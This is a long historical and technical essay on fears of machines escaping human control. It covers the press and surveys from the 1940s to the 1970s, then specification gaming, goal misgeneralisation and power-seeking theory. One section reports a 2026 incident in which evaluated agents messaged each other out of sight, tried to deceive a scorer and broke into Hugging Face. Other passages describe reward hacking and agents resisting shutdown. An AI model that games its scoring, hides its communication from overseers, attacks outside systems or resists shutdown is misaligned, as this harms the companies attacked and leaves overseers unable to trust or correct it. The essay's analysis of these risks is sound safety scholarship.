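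Other newspapers referred to Frankenstein. In 1962 Rosenblatt complained that the press had behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds" and quoted an Oklahoma headline, "Frankenstein Monster Designed by Navy Robot That Thinks". The newspaper probably printed this on two lines, with "Robot That Thinks" describing the Navy's monster, although read literally it means that a thinking robot had designed the monster. Open Book Collective records another headline from that year, "Shades of Frankenstein!"

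Rosenblatt had some reason to complain, but he had helped create the excitement. In his own article about the project that year, he also described a machine that needed no human training or control.

The comparison with Frankenstein is more apt than the headline writers may have realised, because the creature in Mary Shelley's 1818 novel learns from nearly everything he perceives, including how people treat him. He learns to speak by watching a family through a crack in a wall, and later learns to read. He turns violent after the family and his maker reject him, which he can resent because he already wants company. The perceptron had no wants, so training it on marked cards could not have made it feel rejected.

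In 1958, journalists presented the perceptron as a general machine by listing the many skills it was expected to have. They also hinted that people might be unable to correct it, since a machine that reproduces itself would be hard to recall. They didn't mention how hard it is to see what a learning machine has learned, although the perceptron was the best example yet of this opacity. Opacity would have been a more accurate reason for concern than the idea of a monster.

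### Wiener answers the magazine

Newspapers covered Wiener's warning after his December 1959 lecture. Pessimists Archive reports that they treated him as a new, better-educated Samuel Butler. The coverage gave him a large audience, but it put more emphasis on machines dominating people than on his point about giving a machine a badly stated purpose.

In February 1964, just over three weeks before he died, Wiener had another chance to explain himself in *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview in U.S. News & World Report. The interviewer asked in several ways whether machines would take over, and each time Wiener turned the discussion back to people.

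| Question | Wiener's answer |
|---|---|
| Could machines get the upper hand? | Yes, if people are too lazy to decide what they should leave to machines |
| Will machines be smarter than people? | If people are not smarter, the result will be suicide, not assassination |
| Could machines learn more than people? | Not for a long time, if ever, and only because people had stopped learning |
| Are robots that take over the earth science fiction? | Yes, unless people leave everything to "Tin Mike" |
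| Could machines declare war and doom mankind? | Only if people create an arrangement that lets them |

Wiener used the name "Tin Mike" for the obliging machine that people hoped would make their decisions. He thought people used computers intelligently in only about one case in ten, and that in the other cases they were often trying to buy intelligence they didn't have.

Wiener's most specific warning was again about war games. A computer with a badly chosen criterion for winning could "win the war technically and destroy everything". He wanted a machine that would tell people what would happen if they pushed the button in many different circumstances, and above all when not to push it. He did not want the machine to decide when to push it.

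The interview therefore kept the problem of purpose, which most coverage had dropped. It omitted much of what Wiener had written in 1960 about speed and opacity. He told the magazine that computers work rapidly, but did not explain why this makes them hard to stop in time. Without that explanation, readers could conclude that lazy owners only need to pay attention, when even an attentive operator may be too slow.

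The magazine also asked Robert Fano, who directed a large computing project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whether people should halt computer technology. He compared halting it to stopping a river, which people can only channel with dams. He also compared computers to knives, which people do not ban just because someone might use one to kill. A knife does only what its user does with it, so the comparison fits a criminal's use of a computer but not Wiener's war machine, which could destroy a country that had set it up with good intentions.

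### Fortune's reassurance

In Fortune that October, Burck distinguished three fears: that computers might put too many people out of work, that they might become clever enough to humiliate humanity, and that they might tempt people to hand over decisions that people ought to make. He had dismissed the fear about jobs earlier in the same series, so he concentrated on the other two.

Burck answered the fear of superior machine intelligence by stressing that people must tell a computer "not merely what to do, but how". A researcher who wanted original work from a computer would first have to tell it how to be original. Burck relied heavily on Samuel, who expected computers to revise their own rules and even design more powerful computers. Samuel still thought people would stay in charge, because they would first have to understand how to make a machine do these things.

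Samuel had admitted in 1960 that a machine built like a brain might be an exception. He told Burck that the chance of engineers making a reasonable copy of the brain's connections was about the same as the chance of every American having a heart attack on the same night. Burck added an estimate that the parts would cost more than $1 quintillion, at 5 cents a cell and 1 cent a connection. But he also wrote that the brain has about 10 billion cells, each connected to 100 others on average. At those prices, the cost is

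10 billion × $0.05 + 10 billion × 100 × $0.01 = $10.5 billion

This is about a hundred-millionth of the sum he printed. Even with 10,000 connections for every cell, the total would be only about $1 trillion. The price therefore offered much less protection than it seemed to, although Samuel was right that nobody knew how to connect the parts.

Burck took the fear about decisions more seriously. He described a warning from David Johnson, of the University of Washington, and Arthur Kobler, a Seattle psychologist, that people using computers would be tempted to treat unusual problems as routine. A computer might choose the route of a new highway from physical measurements without considering how ugly the road would be. Johnson and Kobler also worried that military systems would react so quickly that the people nominally in charge would have no time to judge. These concerns resemble Wiener's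 argument about speed and badly stated purposes, and they don't depend on the machine having a will.

The psychologist Ulric Neisser gave Burck a reason to fear machines that reverses the story of Frankenstein. He said that if machines really thought as people do, they would be no more frightening than people. He considered computers dangerous decision-makers because they pursued one goal at a time, while people have many motives at once. An official choosing the route of a highway, for example, may also care about his neighbours, his reputation and the view.

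Burck replied that the warnings were one-sided, and that their existence showed people would probably heed them. He also argued that a company that surrendered its judgment to a computer would lose to smarter competitors. This may be true if the computer's decisions are bad, but if they are usually good, a company that stops to check each one will fall behind those that don't. Business competition also doesn't protect anyone from a military computer.

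### Life and the self-taught genius

In November 1970 Life published Brad Darrach's *Meet Shaky, the First Electronic Person*. The robot's builders at the Stanford Research Institute spelled its name Shakey. It had wheels, a television camera and a radio link to a computer, and it moved among large blocks in specially prepared rooms. When it was given a task, such as pushing a block to another place, its program worked out a series of steps and the robot tried to carry them out. This was a real advance, but Shakey's ability came mostly from planning, and it had learned very little.

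Darrach attributed a much larger claim to Marvin Minsky, an artificial intelligence researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who denied making it. According to the quotation, a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. It would then educate itself "with fantastic speed", reach genius level in a few months and have incalculable powers a few months later.

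Minsky's forecasts in Fortune six years earlier make his denial plausible but don't prove it. He had told Burck that computers would be smarter than people in many ways in thirty years, or about 1994, while the dates in Life ran from 1973 to 1978. He had also said that a computer might hold a reasonable conversation in ten years, or in five if researchers worked hard, but perhaps never if they loafed. He could have become more confident by 1970, or a reporter could have removed the conditions.

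Whoever made the forecast, it traced the danger to learning, which the press had seldom done. It resembles Good's intelligence explosion, except that the machine improves by studying instead of by designing a better machine. A human teacher could not keep up with a machine that went from average to genius in months, so the machine would have to learn from books or its own experiments and know without help when it had got something right. Shakey could not learn in these ways or check its own answers.

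Life also attributed to Minsky the remark that computers in control might keep people as pets, but the remark doesn't explain why they would want to. It resembles Butler's prediction that machines would treat people as a farmer treats his cattle.

### Where fictional machines get their motives

Novelists and playwrights had to give their machines a motive, and some found better ones than resentment. Karel Čapek's *R.U.R.* (1920), the Czech play that introduced the word "robot", comes closest to the revolt that newspapers liked to imagine. Its robots are artificial workers made from a kind of living matter. The company's scientists want them to feel pain so that they will stop damaging themselves, and one scientist later secretly alters some of them to make them more human. The altered robots lead a revolt that kills nearly everyone. Their desire for power comes mainly from the change in their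 design and has little to do with learning.

The robots in Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands* (1947) become dangerous without revolting. They have orders to serve and obey people and guard them from harm, so they forbid any activity that carries a risk and operate on the brains of people who remain unhappy. Their inventor cannot change the orders, because he protected them against tampering. Williamson published the story a year before *Cybernetics*, and it illustrates the danger Wiener described better than almost any news report. It also suggests that learning could have helped, since robots able to revise their idea of harm might have noticed how miserable their owners were.

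Learning drives the plot of D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966). The United States gives control of its nuclear missiles to a computer and seals it so that nobody can interfere. Colossus discovers a similar Soviet machine, and the two exchange mathematics that their makers soon can't follow. When the governments cut the connection, the machines use their missiles to force the governments to restore it. Colossus then takes over the world to prevent war, which is roughly the task people gave it. The novel uses all six assumptions, but its characters give up control of the missiles and the ability to switch Colossus off before it has learned anything.

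Thomas J. Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977) begins with a student who writes a program to break into computers without being caught. The program spreads through telephone lines, gathers storage, learns to hide, and eventually becomes intelligent enough to defend itself. It can be dangerous without hating anyone. Its wish to survive grows out of an ordinary instruction, since it can't break into more computers once its victims have found and deleted it.

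## What did the public believe, and how did researchers respond?

Headlines and novels show only what writers thought people would read. Some of the earliest good evidence of what readers believed comes from 1963, when Robert S. Lee surveyed Americans' attitudes to computers. By then newspapers had been writing about electronic brains for seventeen years, and few of their readers had ever used a computer.

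### Lee's two outlooks

Lee published his results in Public Opinion Quarterly in 1970, as "Social Attitudes and the Computer Revolution". His earlier article in the trade magazine Datamation, in the December 1966 issue titled *The Social Implications of Information Processing*, probably describes the same survey. In it, he drew on 3,000 personal interviews and found the public uneasy about the computer's supposed ability to think.

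He found two outlooks. In one, the computer was a beneficial tool. In the other, it was an "awesome thinking machine". Martin (1995), in *ENIAC*, a study of how the press introduced that early American computer, lists five statements that go with the second outlook:

- computers can think the way a person thinks
- they make you feel that machines can be smarter than people
- there is no limit to what they can do
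- electronic brain machines are rather strange and frightening
- they are so amazing that they stagger the imagination

The same person can hold both outlooks, because they are not opposite ends of one scale. Suppose that 70 people in 100 see computers as a useful tool, 40 see them as awesome thinking machines, and the two views are unrelated. Then 28 people (70 per cent of the 40) would hold both views, and the other 12 would be awed by computers without finding them useful. A computer company that took all 40 for opponents would be wrong about the 28 who hold both.

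A random sample of 3,000 normally puts a percentage within about two points of the true figure, so Lee had enough interviews, but the five statements only partly cover the early argument. Agreeing that computers have no limit comes close to generality, the first of the argument's six assumptions. However, none of the statements is about a machine with aims of its own, or about whether people could stop one. Somebody could find computers frightening because they might take his job, or because they were large and he did not understand them.

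The fourth statement also uses the newspapers' phrase "electronic brains", so anyone who agreed with it was reacting partly to that phrase. If the interviewer had said "calculating machines", fewer people might have found the machines strange.

### The surveys of the 1970s

In 1971 the American Federation of Information Processing Societies (AFIPS), a group of professional bodies, surveyed the public with Time magazine. *Public Believes Computers Make Life Better But Expresses Major Concerns* (1972), a short report in the journal Computer, probably describes this survey. Most Americans thought computers were making life better, but they had serious concerns in several areas.

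In 1975 the magazine Creative Computing ran its own survey, which Ahl (1976) reported in *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society*. Of the adults surveyed, 92 per cent agreed that a person cannot escape the influence of computers, almost the same share as in the 1971 survey. People who received computer-printed bills every month could agree with this as a statement of fact, even though it sounds alarming.

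The other answers show more about what worried people, including several effects that a machine could have without learning anything. According to Creative Computing, more than a third thought that computers dehumanise society to some extent, and about a quarter thought that they take more jobs than they create. Nearly half believed that computer predictions influence elections.

In a 1981 survey, Australians also worried about jobs and about the control computers could exercise over their lives. The second worry is closer to what Wiener and Good feared, but "control" is ambiguous. It could also refer to the power a government gains over its citizens by keeping computer files on them, even though the government may fully control the computer.

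### Did the press create the awesome thinking machine?

In 1993 C. Dianne Martin, a computer scientist at George Washington University, argued in Communications of the ACM that the press had created the myth of the awesome thinking machine. Her 1995 paper applies this argument to the February 1946 press conference where ENIAC's builders and the US Army showed the computer to reporters.

The ENIAC demonstration was certainly meant to impress. The mathematician Arthur Burks told reporters he would add 5,000 numbers together, pressed a button, and had the result before they looked up. ENIAC then calculated the path of a shell in 20 seconds, less than the 30 seconds the shell would have taken to reach its target. Martin thinks the show was also meant to answer scientists who considered the machine a waste of money, and to win support for funding its successor. Newspapers chose pictures of a huge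 room of wires and lights, in which the people looked small, over a group photograph of the eight men responsible.

Martin examined 43 newspaper articles and five journal articles from 1946 and 1947, mostly through their headlines. She noted the nouns, adjectives and verbs that writers used for the machine. The words "brain", "robot", "human", "calculator" and "computer" recurred. Writers described the machine as fast, intelligent, infallible and conscious.

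Martin's evidence shows that this language was common, but not how dominant it was. She prints 36 headlines in five groups, and the largest group has 11 headlines that call ENIAC a calculator or a computer. Some of these also have an excited tone, and one compares the machine to Einstein. The articles also come from the files of a lawsuit over the ENIAC patent, where people had kept them for their own purposes. Martin acknowledged that she was assuming they were representative.

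It is even harder to show that the headlines shaped what people believed. Martin has no survey from before the press conference, and Lee's interviews came seventeen years after it, when people had also had years of television and science fiction. Martin points out that the surveys found "exactly the images" the press had presented. That fits her account, but the same match would appear if journalists had written what their readers already thought, and she notes that newspapers competed by catering to popular taste. She also cites Joseph Klapper, who held that the press contributes to people's attitudes but is not their main cause.

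A better test would compare similar people who had seen different coverage. If readers of a newspaper that used "electronic brain" became more awed than readers of one that used "calculator", Martin's case would be much stronger. Her evidence supports her claim about the press better than her claim about the public.

### The makers' corrections

The people who built the machines tried to temper the public reaction almost at once. The War Department cautioned in February 1946 that ENIAC did not replace creative human thinking. That October, a pupil at a Mennonite school in Lancaster wrote to John Mauchly, one of ENIAC's two inventors, about doing an algebra problem on a computer. Mauchly replied that a calculating machine can do only arithmetic, and that somebody must first work out which arithmetic it should do. Bigger and faster machines therefore made training mathematicians more necessary.

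Turing was harsher in a newspaper article of November 1946 about the ACE, the computer he was designing. He rejected the idea that it could completely replace the human brain, and said that the fashion for belittling human reason was "a path which leads straight to Nazism". Less than five years later he told a radio audience that people should expect machines to take control. He may have changed his mind, or he may have distinguished between the ACE and a machine that had been educated.

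IBM built the Mark I calculator for Harvard, and the public first saw it in 1944. IBM's president, Thomas J. Watson, insisted on a stainless steel case with blinking lights because he wanted the machine to look futuristic. But by 1960, IBM's experts were telling newspaper readers that electronic brains would not take over the world. A company can want customers to be impressed by a machine without being afraid to buy it.

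The wider industry worried mostly about the fear that computers would destroy jobs. A Penn State article that draws on a researcher named Yood describes a full-scale publicity campaign by the makers of business machines to counter this fear, including testimony before Congress. Cartoonists had already joked about it. In one cartoon, an angry boss tells an employee to stop thinking because the firm has an electronic brain for that.

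The industry's defenders could use figures to argue about jobs, but nobody had figures of this kind for loss of control. In the same issue of Datamation as Lee's article, the economist Martin Gainsbrugh estimated that unemployment had averaged 4.7 per cent from 1900 to 1929 and around 5 per cent from 1940 to 1965. He concluded that automation had added little to it. The comparison is rough, since the second period includes a world war that put almost everyone to work, but it was an attempt to check the fear against evidence.

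### Armer asks for tolerance

Paul Armer worked on computers at the RAND Corporation, a research institute funded largely by the Air Force. In "Attitudes Toward Intelligent Machines" (1960), he tried to improve the climate for research on machine intelligence because he believed that hostile attitudes were holding it back. He asked people who were sure that machines could not think to tolerate research into the question, though he did not expect to change their minds.

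Armer answered partly by treating intelligence as a continuum with many dimensions, rather than something a machine either has or lacks. On this view, a computer of 1960 was far ahead of any person at multiplication but far behind a small child at recognising a face. The same idea would have been useful for discussing danger, as Wiener's bottle factory shows. But Armer was defending the field against people who thought it absurd or offensive, so he had little reason to discuss what might go wrong if it succeeded.

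### Taube denies the premise

Mortimer Taube attacked the field the next year in *Computers and Common Sense: The Myth of Thinking Machines* (1961), arguing that much of the work on machine translation and learning machines was not proper science. He had worked as a librarian and made his name with a new method of indexing documents, so he knew something about what computers could do with text. Computers manipulate symbols by formal rules, and Taube held that human thought and language depend on meanings that no such rules capture. He also complained that researchers treated abilities they hoped machines would have as ones machines already had.

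That complaint was often fair, as the Navy's claims for the perceptron show. The argument about meaning is more doubtful, and it doesn't make machines safe. Even if Taube was right that a missile computer will never understand what a city is, the computer can still sacrifice twenty cities to win a badly scored war game.

Taube may even have helped promote the idea he was attacking. *Imagining the Thinking Machine*, a study of artificial intelligence as a technological myth, argues that critics and believers built the myth together, because controversy wins attention and space in public debate. This usefully corrects Martin, who attributes the myth mostly to journalists. It also suggests why the argument got stuck on whether machines could think, even though Wiener's warning did not depend on that question.

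### Weizenbaum and the programs nobody understands

Joseph Weizenbaum came to the subject through ELIZA, a program he wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the mid-1960s. It imitated a psychotherapist by turning a person's typed remarks into questions. ELIZA understood nothing and did not learn, but people confided in it. His secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it.

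In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Joseph Weizenbaum wrote about what people had already handed over to computers. In one chapter, he explains how large programs become incomprehensible. Over many years, programmers add pieces to handle new cases, others patch those pieces when they cause trouble elsewhere, and some of the programmers leave. Eventually nobody understands the whole system, including the people who maintain it.

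Simple arithmetic shows how fast this gets out of hand. If any two parts of a program can affect each other, a program with n parts has

n (n − 1) / 2

pairs to check. Ten parts make 45 pairs, 100 parts make 4,950, and 1,000 parts make 499,500. Effects that involve three parts at once are not even in the count.

Weizenbaum therefore reached opacity, the second of the six assumptions, without assuming that machines learn. Programmers had written every line of these big systems, as Samuel's defence of machines required, yet no one could say why a system did what it did. He quoted Wiener on machines that people understand too late, and thought that governments and armed forces already depended on some such machines.

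As a remedy, he argued that people should not give computers tasks that call for wisdom, even if a computer could do them to some extent. This moral position offered little help to an engineer who had to build a large system anyway. Some of his colleagues took the book as an attack on their field.

### Why so little research followed

By the mid-1970s, Wiener, Good and Weizenbaum had published warnings, but very few researchers were studying how to keep a learning machine under control.

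Some researchers took the danger seriously. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* describes a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near machine intelligence. Asked about the risk of intelligent machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half of those who answered called it negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming". The British researcher Donald Michie, who reported the results, gave few details of the method, and it isn't clear who ran the poll. If the results are even roughly right, many people in the field saw a serious risk but worked on other problems.

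The explanation best supported by evidence from the time is that the machines were weak. Samuel advised examining brain-like machines closely if practical ones ever appeared, which amounted to putting the work off. The scientists in the 1972 poll were split between expecting human-level machines in about 20 years, in about 50, and later than that, so many could reasonably leave the problem to their successors.

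But some leaders of the field expected much faster progress. American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* quotes Minsky's 1967 forecast that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be largely solved within a generation. Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, predicted that machines would be able to do any human work by 1985. People who believed this had good reason to think about control immediately. By 1982 Minsky was calling the problem one of the hardest that scientists had ever taken on.

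Even with weak machines, researchers could have done some useful work. In a footnote, Samuel described how his draughts program could have satisfied its learning rule without learning to play. This was a small, harmless case of a machine doing well on the wrong measure, but nobody seems to have seen it as the start of a new field of study.

The evidence that researchers feared for their funding is thinner. Armer's paper shows that at least one insider thought hostile attitudes could hold research back, but not that he or anyone else kept quiet about risks to protect a grant. More direct testimony is recent. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, reports that senior researchers contacted the people who wrote a paper on deliberately malevolent AI because they worried about its effect on the field's development and funding. He also compares the industry's conflict of interest to that of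 tobacco companies. Yampolskiy campaigns for more attention to AI risk, and skeptics with a conflict of interest could still be right. His testimony also can't show what people were thinking in 1965.

Much the same is true of the association with fiction. Rosenblatt disliked the Frankenstein headlines, and young scientists may have decided not to build careers on a subject that newspapers linked with monsters, though this is a guess. The clearest document is from 2009, when a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence reviewed the idea of losing control of intelligent machines. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, the panel was sceptical of "the radical views expressed by futurists and science-fiction authors", a description that groups a statistician like Good with novelists.

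Some researchers simply had reasons to doubt the argument. Yampolskiy quotes Michael Shermer, the founder of Skeptic magazine, who objects that every such disaster needs a long chain of conditions and fails if any one of them does. The early argument needs six. If each had an 80 per cent chance of holding and they were independent, all six would hold together about 26 per cent of the time:

0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26

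The steps are not independent, because a fast and opaque machine is also harder to correct, so the true figure would be higher than 26 per cent given these numbers. Even a 26 per cent chance would be too high to ignore. The objection holds only if several of the steps are unlikely, as Samuel believed of a machine having purposes of its own.

Doubt about the timing was reasonable too, but when to start also depended on how long the work would take. If dangerous machines are 50 years off and it takes 20 years to learn how to control them, researchers can wait 30 years, but if it takes 60, they are already ten years late. Yampolskiy makes this point against people who call the danger too distant. In 1972 nobody knew how far off such machines were or how long it would take to learn to control them.

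### A later poll

In February 2016 CBS News polled 1,021 American adults by telephone on whether human or artificial intelligence posed the greater threat to humanity. About two in three chose human intelligence and 30 per cent artificial intelligence. These results can't be compared with Lee's, because he asked whether computers could think and whether they were frightening, while CBS asked people to rank two threats. The answers don't distinguish well between the early arguments either, since someone who agreed with Wiener that the danger lies in what people ask machines to do could easily have chosen human intelligence.

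## How do later technical accounts explain the danger?

Turing gave no reason why an educated machine would have aims its teachers did not share, and Samuel thought a machine's aims could come only from its programmer. Later researchers mostly accepted Samuel's point and asked how a machine could do harm anyway. It might earn a high score in a way nobody wanted, learn the wrong aim from a correct score, or use harmful means towards a harmless aim. Critch and Russell count Wiener's warning about the purpose people put into a machine among the forerunners of this work.

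### Specification gaming

Wiener's bottle factory is an example of specification gaming, because it meets the stated objective in a way its owner did not want. A program that learns also takes its objective literally, but it tries many kinds of behaviour and keeps whatever scores well, so it can find loopholes that its designer never considered.

In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at the AI company OpenAI, described a program that had learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed a program rewarded for points would learn to finish the race. Instead it found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire and crashed into other boats, but it scored about 20 per cent more than human players on average.

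Hard tasks make this problem worse, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever the system did before it got a reward. Suppose that in 10,000 attempts at a hard task, two succeed honestly and eight others earn the reward through a loophole. Training then strengthens the behaviour in all ten, including the eight that cheated. If the task is impossible, only cheating can earn the reward.

### The attack on Hugging Face

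In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Each agent was a running copy of a language model that could use tools, such as a browser or a command line. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI.

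Each agent had a task from ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity problems. It had to use one named flaw in a program to obtain a secret string, called a flag, as proof of success. The instructions ruled out any other route. But ExploitGym's designers had unintentionally included tasks that nobody could solve this way. OpenAI later found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those tasks were 22 per cent of the set but 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other.

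OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages in a shared software store, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags, so they could have submitted the right answers. But they had concluded from a paper about ExploitGym that the scorer would also check how they had obtained a flag. They spent days looking for ways to deceive this check, although as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never put it in place.

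This search led to the attack. Some agents reasoned that records stored at Hugging Face might show how the scorer worked, and about 700 agents eventually joined the attack. They used login details that people had left exposed online and weaknesses in Hugging Face's software to reach parts of the company's internal systems.

METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer. It inferred this partly from the reasoning they wrote down before they acted. OpenAI says more simply that they were looking for solutions to copy. METR's explanation fits the details better, because many agents had already decided that their tasks had no solution. However, METR's investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose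 records it was reading. On either account, the agents were seeking a passing score rather than the skill the test was supposed to measure.

#### Were the agents still learning?

In early August, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) suspected that the attack had happened during training and thought this might be the key to what went wrong. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published later that month, reports that it happened during evaluations. An evaluation measures a model and normally leaves its weights unchanged, so OpenAI was probably not retraining the agents while they attacked.

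Their earlier training matters more. OpenAI reviewed its records and found that it had rewarded similar conduct. In one case, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a weakness that gave it access to the original, copied it and received the reward. During one of the training runs behind the main model in the attack, agents also probed their surroundings for unauthorised routes more and more often.

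These agents differ from Wiener's literal machine, the factory that obeys a foolish order, because they were given a sensible order and broke it. In their own reasoning, they acknowledged that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. The foolish order was implicit in their training, where OpenAI had rewarded results without always noticing how the agents got them. When people's instructions to a learning machine conflict with what they reward, it may follow the rewards.

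#### How unusual was it?

OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that required a combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. It also reports that agents can be more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they run with ChatGPT's instructions and controls.

A hundredfold reduction is valuable, but large numbers of agents could still produce attacks. If it lowered the rate from one run in 100 to one in 10,000, 30,000 runs would still produce about three. Impossible tasks are also fairly ordinary, since OpenAI acknowledges that, at the scale of its training, it is hard to make sure every problem can be solved as intended. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. An attack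 by hundreds of cooperating agents was new, but it resulted from a kind of cheating that had been seen before.

### Goal misgeneralisation

Better scoring would not remove every danger, because a system can learn the wrong goal even when the scoring is correct. In goal misgeneralisation, a system learns a goal that matches the intended one only during training, then competently pursues it in new situations. Its score there is low because the scoring still reflects the intended goal, whereas a system that games its specification scores highly.

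Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earned a reward of 10, and there were no other rewards. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. They then put the coin in random places and observed the trained agent.

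The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In training, "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same rewards, so the agent could not have learned from them which one its trainers meant. More practice of the same kind would not have helped. A later paper on the problem, *CoinRun* (2023), trained its standard agent on 100,000 different levels for 200 million time steps, but every level also had the coin on the right.

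#### Two wrong goals in one program

Langosco and colleagues also examined what their agent had learned. One part of the agent chose moves and another estimated how much reward was coming. Across 950 images from the game, the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to the estimate, which was much higher near the end of the level. The researchers then changed the wall at the end of the level so that the agent could walk through it. The estimate was highest just before the wall, so an agent guided by it should have stopped there. Instead, the agent went through the wall in all 114 cases where it reached it. The part that estimated reward had learned to value the wall and the part that chose moves had learned to go right, but neither had learned to value the coin.

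This suggests that examining one part of a machine may not reveal its goal. It also makes Turing's remark about the ignorant teacher more precise, since a teacher may know every reward the pupil has received and still not know what the pupil has learned to pursue.

A low score by itself does not show that an agent has the wrong goal, since a clumsy agent with no goal at all would also score badly. The researchers therefore compared two explanations of an agent's path. They counted a case as goal misgeneralisation if the test reward was low and, on average,

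P(path, if the agent pursues some goal) > P(path, if it pursues none)

They calculated both probabilities in a small grid world. When an agent reliably travelled to where its target used to be, its path was millions of times more probable if it had a goal than if it had none. When an agent had only memorised its moves and got stuck, its path was about 14 times more probable if it had no goal. The definition is clear but hard to apply in larger worlds, where the calculation soon becomes impractical.

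#### Is the remedy cheap?

One objection is that CoinRun is a simple game and the agent's mistake is easy to prevent. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with the coin placed anywhere in the last 20 per cent of the level, and the trained agent then handled coins placed anywhere. *CoinRun* reports a method that learned the right goal without seeing a coin in a new place during its initial training. It kept learning in the new levels, without any information about rewards there.

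These results show that a little variety in training can help a lot, but someone has to vary the right thing. The researchers knew that the coin's position was the problem because they had set it up that way. In another of their games, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze and then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. Its trainers might have meant "yellow things" or "lines", and nothing in the training distinguished the two. In another maze, the target was at first always near the upper right corner, and the agent kept heading for that corner until the researchers varied the target's position over quite a large area.

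The method that learns in the new levels needs to spend time in them first. That is harmless in a video game, but a missile computer that had learned the wrong goal could do harm before anyone discovered the error.

#### Cooperation beyond the task

The Hugging Face incident of 2026 is a possible case. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official messaging tool when a task allowed it, and it believes the agents' use of improvised message boards began as a generalisation from this training. If so, the behaviour follows the same pattern as in CoinRun. Cooperating had always meant helping agents on a shared task, and in the new situation the agents helped whichever agents they found.

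METR describes some agents that risked failing their own tasks, or ended their own runs, to test something for the group. An agent that cared only about its own score would not normally do that, but several of these agents had reasoned that their score was already lost because the scorer would see that they had looked at a flag too early. Another agent set up an experiment for the group, judged that the experiment put its own task at too much risk, and removed it minutes before submitting its answer. The group's interests clearly affected what the agents did, though it is hard to say how much.

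The case is also a less clear example than CoinRun because training had sometimes directly reinforced the improvised messages. OpenAI had therefore accidentally rewarded part of the behaviour, which makes that part specification gaming. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training. The two mechanisms may be difficult to separate in a large system, since exploiting a loophole that is rewarded in training can become a habit that continues where it earns no reward.

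### Instrumental goals

Langosco and colleagues built another game in which an agent earned a reward for each chest it opened and used up a key each time. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so it made sense to collect every key. When the researchers reversed the ratio, half the keys became useless, but the agent had learned to pursue keys for their own sake and still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chests.

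In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that machines with very different purposes will pursue some of the same goals, now called instrumental goals, because these help achieve almost any purpose. His example was a robot built to play chess. A robot can't win games while it is switched off, so a sufficiently capable one would resist being switched off unless its designers took special care to prevent this. It would also have reason to seek more computing power, which could help it play better, and to protect its purpose from change, because it would win fewer games if it had a different purpose.

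Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, developed the argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and the book *Superintelligence* (2014). He added that intelligence and final goals are largely independent, so a very intelligent machine need not have a wise or kind purpose. Together these claims provide the motive missing from Good's story about the power switch.

#### Four states

Alexander Turner and colleagues turned part of this argument into mathematics in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). A small case shows the idea. Imagine an agent that can end up in one of four states, called A, B, C and off, and can reach each one equally easily. Draw a reward for each state independently from the same continuous distribution, so that ties have no chance of happening. Each state is then equally likely to have the highest reward, and

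P(off is best) = 1/4

The best plan therefore avoids the off state in three cases out of four, although nobody gave the agent a goal of surviving. With 99 other states, the off state would be best in only one case out of 100.

The draws do not even have to be independent, as long as the procedure treats the four states alike. Take any four different rewards. There are

4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24

ways to assign them to the states, and off gets the highest reward in six. For each of those six, exchanging off's reward with that of A, B or C gives an assignment in which off is not best. Turner and colleagues used symmetries like this to prove results about much larger environments. In these environments, most reward functions make it optimal to keep more options open, and being switched off usually closes them.

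The theorem concerns the best possible plans for rewards that somebody could have chosen. It does not show that training will produce an agent with such a plan. It also gives no special place to the rewards that developers actually use. Suppose the four rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the designers then add 1 to the reward for being off. Off is now best every time. Or suppose off always earns 0, while each of the other states is equally likely to earn more or less than that, independently of the rest. Off is best only when all the others earn less, which happens in

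1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8

of cases. The answer depends on how people choose the rewards, and they do not draw them from a hat.

#### Gallow's criticism

J. Dmitri Gallow, a philosopher, tested Bostrom's version of the argument in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He imagined a rational machine with randomly chosen desires and asked which choices it would tend to make. He found that it would tend to leave less to chance, keep its present desires, and prefer choices that give it more choices later. He found no tendency towards the other means on Bostrom's list, such as gathering resources. He concluded that these tendencies support the prediction of catastrophe only weakly at best.

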